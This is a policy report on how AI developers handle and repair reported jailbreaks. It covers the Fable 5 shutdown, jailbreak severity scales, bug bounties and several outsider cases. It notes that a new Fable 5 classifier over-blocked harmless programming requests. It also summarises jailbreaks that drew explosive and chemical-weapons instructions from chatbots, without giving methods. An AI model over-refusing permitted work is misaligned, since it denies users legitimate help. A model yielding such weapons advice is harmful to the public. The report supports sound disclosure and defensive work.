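Rerouting and withdrawal can protect the public while engineers work on a better fix. Rerouting is much less disruptive, but it depends on a classifier that recognises the dangerous request and a second model that handles it safely. Withdrawal needs neither, so it may be the only safe choice if a serious flaw affects many subjects and nobody yet knows how to block it.

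### The Fable 5 case

The best-documented repair of a leading chatbot concerned cybersecurity rather than biology. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, having doubled the staff working on its safeguards in the previous month. Amazon researchers then got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

CNAS reports that US officials heard about the bypass within days, and that researchers at several other companies had apparently also found a bypass. Officials wanted Anthropic to act quickly. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

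On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few simple, known vulnerabilities. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every company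 would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

Anthropic later tested its claim that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked as a precaution.

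This is strong evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone might have used it on harder tasks that the other models couldn't do. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to its most powerful models, but the company was judging its own product. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the flaw as minor at most, though Techzine acknowledged knowing few of the specifics. In its 26 June analysis, CNAS still considered the severity contested.

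That day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of organisations, which according to Bove included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

Anthropic repaired the flaw by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may produce information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

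Anthropic did not say how many attempts this figure is based on, and a few dozen blocks in a row would not be enough to establish it. The figure also covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new ones. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is better than a retest by the developer alone, but only Anthropic has made CAISI's verdict public.

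The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the model's strictness when it was first released. Anthropic did not publish how much the false blocks increased, so outsiders can't weigh the increase against the repair's benefit. If the company is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the repair inconvenienced programmers and did little for public safety.

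Anthropic undid some of this in September. It says its newest cybersecurity safeguards, introduced with Fable 5.1, wrongly block 60% fewer requests. This is partly because Fable 5.1 lets users look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. So within three months, Anthropic was openly offering a service close to most of what the Amazon researchers had obtained through a jailbreak. This fits Anthropic's claim that the original flaw was minor. It also shows that a developer can make a reported failure disappear by changing what it allows, so a count of repaired flaws should leave such cases out.

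Nineteen days is longer than the one to ten days Anthropic often needs to adjust a classifier. But the company also had to review Amazon's report and satisfy the government, so the training may have taken much less time. The case is a poor guide to ordinary repairs, because few people who report a failure can get the product taken off the market during the repair.

### A shared scale for severity

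Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July 2026. It rates a cybersecurity jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below.

The rating combines four scores: capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. If the capability gain is zero, the whole rating is zero. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the developer may raise if, for example, no quick repair exists or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another flaw.

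If Anthropic's tests were right, the flaw that took Fable 5 offline would have rated zero. That is convenient for Anthropic, which wrote the first draft just after arguing that the flaw was harmless. The principle is still sensible, because blocking answers that attackers can easily get elsewhere mostly burdens legitimate users. But the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide what attackers can get elsewhere.

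A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. If a company uses the rating to decide how urgently to act, as Anthropic proposes, someone who reports a flaw privately may wait longer for a repair than someone who posts it online. The scoring is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, since fewer people can use a secret technique. To avoid rewarding publication, a developer could set a repair deadline for every confirmed flaw above a certain capability gain, whether or not it is public.

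The industry has since moved closer to a common standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework for rating jailbreaks. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The framework's four components closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft, and each gets a score from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum says companies should handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies, and that a zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

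The framework is unfinished, and the Forum advises against relying on it before the comment period ends on 21 December. It also covers only cybersecurity, so the companies still have no shared way to rate a jailbreak that produces biological weapons advice.

Capability gain would be harder to score in biology. Anthropic could check whether weaker models matched Fable 5 by giving them the same task and testing the code they produced. Nobody can check a pathogen recipe that way, so developers would have to rely on expert opinion and on trials with harmless substitutes, which have given uncertain results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers draw on BioTIER, SecureBio's set of test questions, when they write rules for rating reports. This could help developers decide which questions a chatbot should refuse, but not how much a particular answer would help an attacker.

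CNAS proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks on any subject. Like the industry's versions, it would include how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. It would also include whether the jailbreak keeps working throughout a long conversation or task. This last factor would be especially useful in biology, because OpenAI and Anthropic both expect a beginner to need weeks or months of help.

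### Repairs to biology answers

Published accounts of biological repairs contain much less detail. Kevin Esvelt told the New York Times that after Anthropic's repair, Claude refused questions about an agricultural microbe but suggested an older version that answered them. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford defended this arrangement, saying older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

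Her argument is about how older models behave on average, but the repair concerned one microbe. An older model may contain much less information about new research but still plenty about a pathogen that scientists have studied for decades. In this case, the older model gave the kind of answer the new filter was meant to stop. The company could avoid this by testing each reported question on the older model before switching to it.

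Google reportedly made its repair in newer models, saying the newest ones refuse the more serious requests in the transcripts. The Star does not report that the Times tested this claim.

Later results suggest that Google improved its safeguards without making them secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused many more of SecureBio's high-risk questions in July than in May, but those questions were asked without a jailbreak. In late July, the testing organisation FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that finding a universal jailbreak for the same model cost only about $278. Google may well have stopped its models from answering the requests in the transcripts, but a determined person could probably still have got dangerous answers from Gemini that summer.

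### Where to send a report

Someone who finds a dangerous biology answer has different options depending on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal biology jailbreaks, but only from applicants accepted into their programmes. Google and SpaceXAI exclude all jailbreaks from their bounties.

| Route | What it accepts | Payment | Who can use it | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal biology jailbreaks, currently of GPT-5.6 | $50,000, with smaller sums for partial success | Accepted applicants | Agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings |
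| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Agreement covering even repaired flaws |
| Anthropic's public form | Universal biology jailbreaks | None offered | Anyone | None stated |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | Reporter may publish after agreeing the timing |
| Google's feedback tools | Individual bad answers | None | Any user | None stated |
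| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Problems with the model | None | Anyone | None stated |

OpenAI has broadened its biology programme and raised the payments. The version for GPT-5.5 covered the model only in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and accepted applications only until 22 June. OpenAI now accepts applications all year and asks for each applicant's name, affiliation and experience. But it doesn't guarantee payment to an applicant whose method gets a dangerous answer to only one of the test questions.

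OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty for other problems with its products. The program excludes jailbreaks, such as one that only yields information anyone could find with a search engine (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear repair. A biology jailbreak could qualify, but its finder can't know that in advance.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free access to a model with the company's latest safeguards, along with the questions they must get it to answer. The company scores the answers for accuracy and detail using an internal grading guide. In 2025 its top reward was $26,000, which Anthropic calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a good jailbreak.

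That calculation includes only people who won. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Someone with the same odds would expect to earn about $410 from today's $35,000 reward (4 ÷ 339 × $35,000). The new test uses different questions and classifiers, and experienced attackers have better odds, but most people who try will probably earn nothing.

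Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem at Anthropic when they argue that someone outside these programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that produces weapons advice. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form that anyone can use to submit a universal biology jailbreak, and a person with a less general finding can email the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that other developers lack a comparable route. Google's users, for example, can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot explain the method behind it or track what happens next.

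Google defends its approach by saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which a bounty is poorly suited to reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes fix a whole class of jailbreaks quickly. Even if a repair does need long-term work, Google would still benefit from hearing about the flaw.

Developers rarely promise a response time. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each submission to its ordinary security bounty within three business days, and not to take legal action against people who follow the programme's rules. But it excludes jailbreaks from that programme and asks people to email them to a separate address, so it is unclear whether the same promises apply to jailbreak reports. SpaceXAI sent one reporter only an automated reply.

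After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to start work on a stopgap as soon as it confirmed a flaw of the most severe kind, but neither promise included a deadline for finishing a repair. Anthropic made both promises in a post about cybersecurity and did not say which channels the team would watch, so a biology report might not get the same attention.

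The sharpest difference in confidentiality rules is within Anthropic, between cybersecurity and biology reports. Someone who reports a cybersecurity jailbreak can publish it after agreeing the timing with the company, and can warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. Participants in the biology programme need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to government pressure over Fable 5.

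Developers also have a better reason for some of this secrecy. When a software vulnerability is published, users can protect themselves by installing an update, but they have no comparable protection against a pathogen. This justifies keeping the chatbot's answers secret, but not hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed or how long the repair took. Disclosing those facts would help attackers little and inform customers a good deal.

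Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which reporters would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. Reporters could also warn governments and other affected developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and could benefit from freer publication, but the proposal closely follows long-standing practice in computer security.

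They also want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, though developers don't have to take part.

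## Whose reports get acted on

A company may be more likely to act on a report if it knows the sender or fears the publicity. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's AI ethics team, made this complaint in May 2023 in *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story that appeared in Fortune. She called the handling of flaws "kind of a scattershot approach" in which people found a flaw, it went viral on Twitter, and the company might then fix it if it was egregious enough or the person calling attention to it was influential.

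Chowdhury gave no figures, and she mentioned severity as well as influence. She was also promoting an alternative, an event for which she was the lead coordinator. At that summer's DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, thousands of people would try to break chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. She called the event "a direct pipeline to give feedback to companies".

Outsiders have more options now, though the change was slow. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of some biology jailbreaks, and government institutes test both companies' models under formal agreements. Goldman (2025), in *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, wrote that there was still no way to report unexpected behaviour by an AI model. This was slightly overstated, since OpenAI had a form for such reports by 2024.

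*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, though only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked one. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% promised a response time, compared with 31% of the others.

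### Three outsiders

In September 2024 an artist and hacker known as Amadon got ChatGPT to explain how to make explosives. *Hacker Bypasses ChatGPT’s Security to Generate Explosive Device Instructions* (Apostol, 2024) says a retired University of Kentucky professor judged the instructions largely accurate. Amadon had reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty, which Bugcrowd operates, but learned that it concerned model safety and fell outside the programme's criteria, according to Security Affairs' *Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb*. NDTV reports that Bugcrowd directed him to a different form. OpenAI did not comment on the report, according to GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack*, and there is no public record of a repair.

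Amadon's case is weak evidence that influence matters. The bounty excluded the subject of his report, so a famous professor would probably have got the same answer through the same channel. But the professor might have known an engineer at OpenAI to call instead.

David Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, found a different jailbreak of ChatGPT in November 2024. According to the German technology site heise online, he contacted OpenAI, which referred him to Bugcrowd, and he also tried the FBI and other US agencies without success. He thought the material was too sensitive to give to a third party such as Bugcrowd, according to Digitpatrox, which carries a version of the original BleepingComputer article. Journalists at BleepingComputer then tried with him to reach OpenAI, but also failed.

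Kuszmar finally reached OpenAI through CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to its vulnerability note (2025), CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak, and on 30 January 2025, 45 days after the notice, it announced that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. The fix was apparently incomplete, since BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked with small changes.

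This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the public record, because different senders reported the same flaw. A coordinator's involvement helped but a news outlet's didn't, which suggests that an established contact mattered more than publicity. However, Kuszmar had turned down the channel OpenAI offered him, and CERT/CC's own tests may have given OpenAI better evidence.

In February 2025 Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur and self-described "AI evangelist", publicly alleged that Grok 3 had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons, according to VentureBeat. The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’* reports that he said in a video that he and about nine other people had been trying to reach xAI. Another user wrote that the Grok team ignored private messages, so the only option left was to make the problem trend.

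xAI later made a partial repair, according to OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor. The sequence fits Chowdhury's description, but it doesn't prove that the publicity caused the repair. Grok 3 was only about a week old when Ekenstam complained, and xAI may already have been working on its safeguards.

### Reports from government institutes

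Government testers had much closer contact with the companies. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. By combining these flaws with another attack, someone could have taken over the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws in one business day.

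That figure is for computer security, and OpenAI published no repair times for biology. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI handled more than a dozen detailed reports. It fixed product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

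Anthropic gave both institutes similar access. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily communication during critical phases and one jailbreak so serious that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them. It gives no repair times either.

OpenAI has also quickly fixed problems reported by private security firms. Aurascape says it reported a flaw in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025, got confirmation the same day and saw a patch within two weeks. Townsend, in SecurityWeek, reports that OpenAI accepted a finding by Zenity within a day and fixed the problem in about four days.

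The table brings these cases together. A blank cell means that no date is documented.

| Reporter | Problem | Channel and date | First reply | Repair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amadon | ChatGPT jailbreak | OpenAI's bounty, by September 2024 | | | Security Affairs |
| David Kuszmar | ChatGPT jailbreak | Direct contact, around November 2024 | | | heise online |
| CERT/CC, for Kuszmar | The same jailbreak | Notice to OpenAI, 16 December 2024 | | By 30 January 2025, apparently incomplete | CERT/CC |
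| Linus Ekenstam and others | Grok's answers on chemical weapons | Messages to xAI and public posts, February 2025 | | By early March 2025, partial | The Daily Dot, OECD |
| CAISI and AISI | Jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers | Formal agreements, 2024–2025 | | | Anthropic |
| AISI | Weaknesses in OpenAI's biology safeguards | Regular meetings, May to August 2025 | | | OpenAI |
| CAISI | Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Joint testing, July 2025 | | Within one business day | OpenAI |
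| Aurascape | Software flaw in ChatGPT | Report to OpenAI, 4 August 2025 | Same day | Within two weeks | Aurascape |
| Zenity | Flaw involving AI agents | Report to OpenAI, 4 June 2026 | Within a day | 8 June 2026 | Townsend |

These cases differ most clearly by the kind of problem reported. The three precise repair times are all for security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within two weeks whether a government institute or a private firm reported them. None of the biology reports has a published repair time, even where a government made the report. Being a developer's partner doesn't guarantee a quick repair either, since Amazon is an Anthropic partner and Fable 5 was offline for 19 days after Amazon's report.

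Some direct testimony suggests that connections help. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved access to its programmes. People without such contacts might get no reply. This evidence comes from informal discussions with a sample that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge was imperfect, and it concerns access and replies more than whether problems get fixed. Kevin Esvelt had consulted for Anthropic before the company adjusted Claude's filters over a threat he had raised, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a stranger with the same evidence would have had the same result.

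### Other explanations for the gap

Government testers may get faster repairs because they send better reports. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. With this access, a tester can often identify which safeguard failed, while an outsider usually sees only that ChatGPT answered.

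Connections still matter even if companies act on a report because its evidence is better. The companies gave this access to testers they trusted, so if the access led to a better report, the connection helped.

Severity also explains part of the difference. CAISI's attack could have harmed innocent users by letting an intruder take over their sessions. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own conversation, and Piao and colleagues found that Google gives this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, whose victims would be outside the conversation, but it helps explain why a security team might put off a jailbreak report.

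Duplicate reports can also leave people without a reply. If ten people report the same kind of Grok answer to xAI, the company needs only one good report to fix the problem, and the other nine people may think it ignored them. An automatic reply with a case number would easily solve this.

Trusted contacts save a company time. Suppose that one in 50 reports from strangers describes a serious flaw, compared with one in two from testers the company knows. Staff who check 100 reports would then find about two serious flaws if the reports came from strangers and about 50 if they came from known testers. It is reasonable to read the known testers' reports first, but never reading the rest is much harder to justify, because a stranger may have found the most serious flaw.

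Ordinary software has a similar problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on software vulnerabilities, finds that whether a flaw gets fixed appears to depend on how the report reaches the code's owner. Only 5% to 26% of reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers led to a fix. This low rate predates language models, so machine-written reports can't be the original cause, though large numbers of them could make the problem worse.

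The known cases are a poor sample. OpenAI chose to publish its one-day repair, and journalists wrote about Kuszmar because OpenAI had been so hard to reach. Someone whose report led to a repair after three weeks would probably attract no attention, nor would someone who got no answer and gave up. The known cases therefore exaggerate the contrast between very good and very bad treatment, and they can't show how common either is.

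### What data would settle it

The most useful figure would be the median repair time for each type of reporter, among flaws of equal severity. A developer could calculate it from records it probably already has: the date each report arrived, the channel, the type of reporter, and the dates when staff first replied, confirmed the flaw and repaired it. Duplicate reports should count as one repair, but each reporter's wait for a reply should count separately.

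Someone who doesn't know who reported a flaw should rate its severity. Otherwise, a company that takes strangers less seriously might also rate the flaws they report as less severe. Its figures would then make it appear to treat equally severe flaws the same, because the bias would be hidden in the ratings.

The figures must also include flaws that were never repaired. Suppose a company receives ten equally serious reports from known testers and ten from strangers. Within a month it repairs nine of the flaws the testers reported, after a median of ten days, and three of those the strangers reported, after a median of five. It never repairs the rest. If the company counts only completed repairs, it seems to act twice as fast on strangers' reports. The share repaired within a month is a more accurate comparison, at 90% for testers and 30% for strangers.

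Software researchers already have some of this data. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes software flaws on to the companies responsible, publishes the dates of each report and the later release. Using 1,417 of its advisories, the *SoK* survey calculates that the median time between report and release was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians cover only flaws that the companies fixed, so they too leave out the worst cases.

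In 2026 the median repair time for flaws in Google's Chrome browser was 36 to 45 days for outside reports, but 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. The latter reports may have been clearer, concerned worse flaws or come from organisations that Google knows. The figures lack severity ratings, so they can't separate these explanations, and a simple list of repair times for chatbots would have the same limitation.

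To isolate the effect of a sender's name, a developer could hide it from reviewers for a random half of all reports and have another employee pass on any questions. If problems reported by strangers were fixed faster when the names were hidden, the reviewers must have been favouring people they knew. The experiment would not measure the advantage that government testers get from special access, because their reports would still contain better evidence.

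One company may receive too few serious biology reports to reach a firm answer. Several companies could pool their figures, which would also make individual reporters harder to identify. Until they do, Chowdhury's claim is plausible but unproven for biology jailbreaks.

### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Some outsiders may never send a report because they fear the company's response. Terms of service usually forbid the requests a tester needs to make. Longpre and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Journalists also face legal risks. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

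Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises, which they call safe harbours. The legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. The technical one would commit it to try not to penalise these testers' accounts, and to offer an appeal if it did. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes a similar case to US policymakers.

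Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research after reading an early draft, though it left the scope somewhat unclear. None of the seven developers in the 2024 study offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. By 2025, Piao and colleagues found some form of legal protection in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

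In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other businesses, introduced a standard promise to protect good-faith AI researchers, which its customers can choose to adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The promise builds on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. HackerOne says it covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A company that builds its product on someone else's model therefore can't protect a tester from the model's developer.

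One objection is that an attacker could claim to be a tester. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on the person's conduct, which the company or a court could judge afterwards, and would not cover crimes or people who broke the disclosure rules. This works well for most chatbot flaws but less well for biological weapons, because an attacker who gets a correct answer has what he wanted before anyone judges his conduct.

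For biology, approving testers in advance would be safer. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could do this, so that developers don't choose their own critics. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse by the people it approved. But a skilled person without an affiliation might still struggle to get approval, and would then need a contact at a university instead of one at OpenAI. Legal protection for testers also doesn't oblige developers to fix the problems testers report.

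### Standard reports and a shared coordinator

A standard report form, like the one Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2025, could reduce the advantage of experienced testers. Stanford HAI describes it as a report card that borrows common elements from software security, so that companies can reproduce flaws and decide which to handle first. An outsider who has never reported a flaw would know what evidence to include, and every company could accept the same document.

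A complete report of a biology jailbreak would itself be dangerous, because it would contain a method for getting past the safeguards and possibly a correct answer about a pathogen. Kuszmar's reluctance to give his findings to Bugcrowd was therefore reasonable, even though it slowed him down. The reporting form could at first ask only for the general subject and the model, and the reporter could send the rest through a secure channel once a qualified person has replied.

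A form also makes it easier to send many weak reports. Piao and colleagues found that some companies already ask people to disclose whether they used AI to write a report. The disclosure doesn't show whether the flaw is real, so somebody still has to test it.

A shared coordinator could do that testing and then contact the company through people it knows. CERT/CC did this for Kuszmar, who had found a genuine flaw but had no working contact. A coordinator could also combine reports of the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue more generally that AI needs the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago.

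The British government has encouraged companies to set up their own programmes. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI said bounties for getting past AI safeguards could be useful in the way disclosure is for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also suggested principles for running such programmes and warned that companies might otherwise mishandle reports, according to Professional Security.

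Spies and criminals would want to steal a central collection of biology jailbreaks. The coordinator would need secure systems and staff who can judge biological answers, and it should delete the most dangerous details once a fix has passed its tests. The coordinator also couldn't force a company to act. OpenAI answered CERT/CC, but the jailbreak reportedly still worked after the announcement.

### Why software deadlines fit poorly

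Software researchers pressure slow companies by setting a publication date. Longpre and colleagues say that reports are usually kept confidential for 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative allows 120. The Initiative's median times of 96 to 119 days suggest that many companies work to the deadline. A deadline also helps people without influence, because the company knows that even a stranger's report will become public.

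This system assumes that the company can fix the flaw and that publishing it helps users protect themselves. Both are usually true of ordinary software, whose users can install an update.

Neither assumption holds well for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote Google's view that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible", and found that OpenAI had excluded some AI problems because they could not be fixed directly. A repair may stop only the reported wording, so publishing the method may never become safe.

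In Kuszmar's case, CERT/CC followed normal practice and published an explanation of the flaw along with the news that OpenAI had mitigated it. If BleepingComputer was right that small changes revived the jailbreak, the explanation could have helped people who wanted to use it. The consequences could be much worse if a jailbreak produced accurate advice about a pathogen, because a company can't take back advice that people have copied.

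Companies could exploit this argument to keep every failure secret indefinitely. If no repair is ever complete, a developer can always say that it is too early to publish. A reporter who accepts this loses the main way to make the company act, and customers never find out how long the company took to do so.

Under a better deadline, the reporter or coordinator could publish the company's name, the model, the date of the report, the general severity and whether the model had passed an independent retest after 90 days. The prompts and answers would stay secret for as long as they remained dangerous. Confirming that a jailbreak exists may still encourage attackers to look for it, so the coordinator should be able to delay publication for an exceptionally dangerous flaw if the company is making progress on a repair.

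Ekenstam had an audience when private messages to xAI failed, and Kuszmar eventually had CERT/CC. Under this rule, someone with neither could still embarrass a company that did nothing about a report, without publishing anything an attacker could use.
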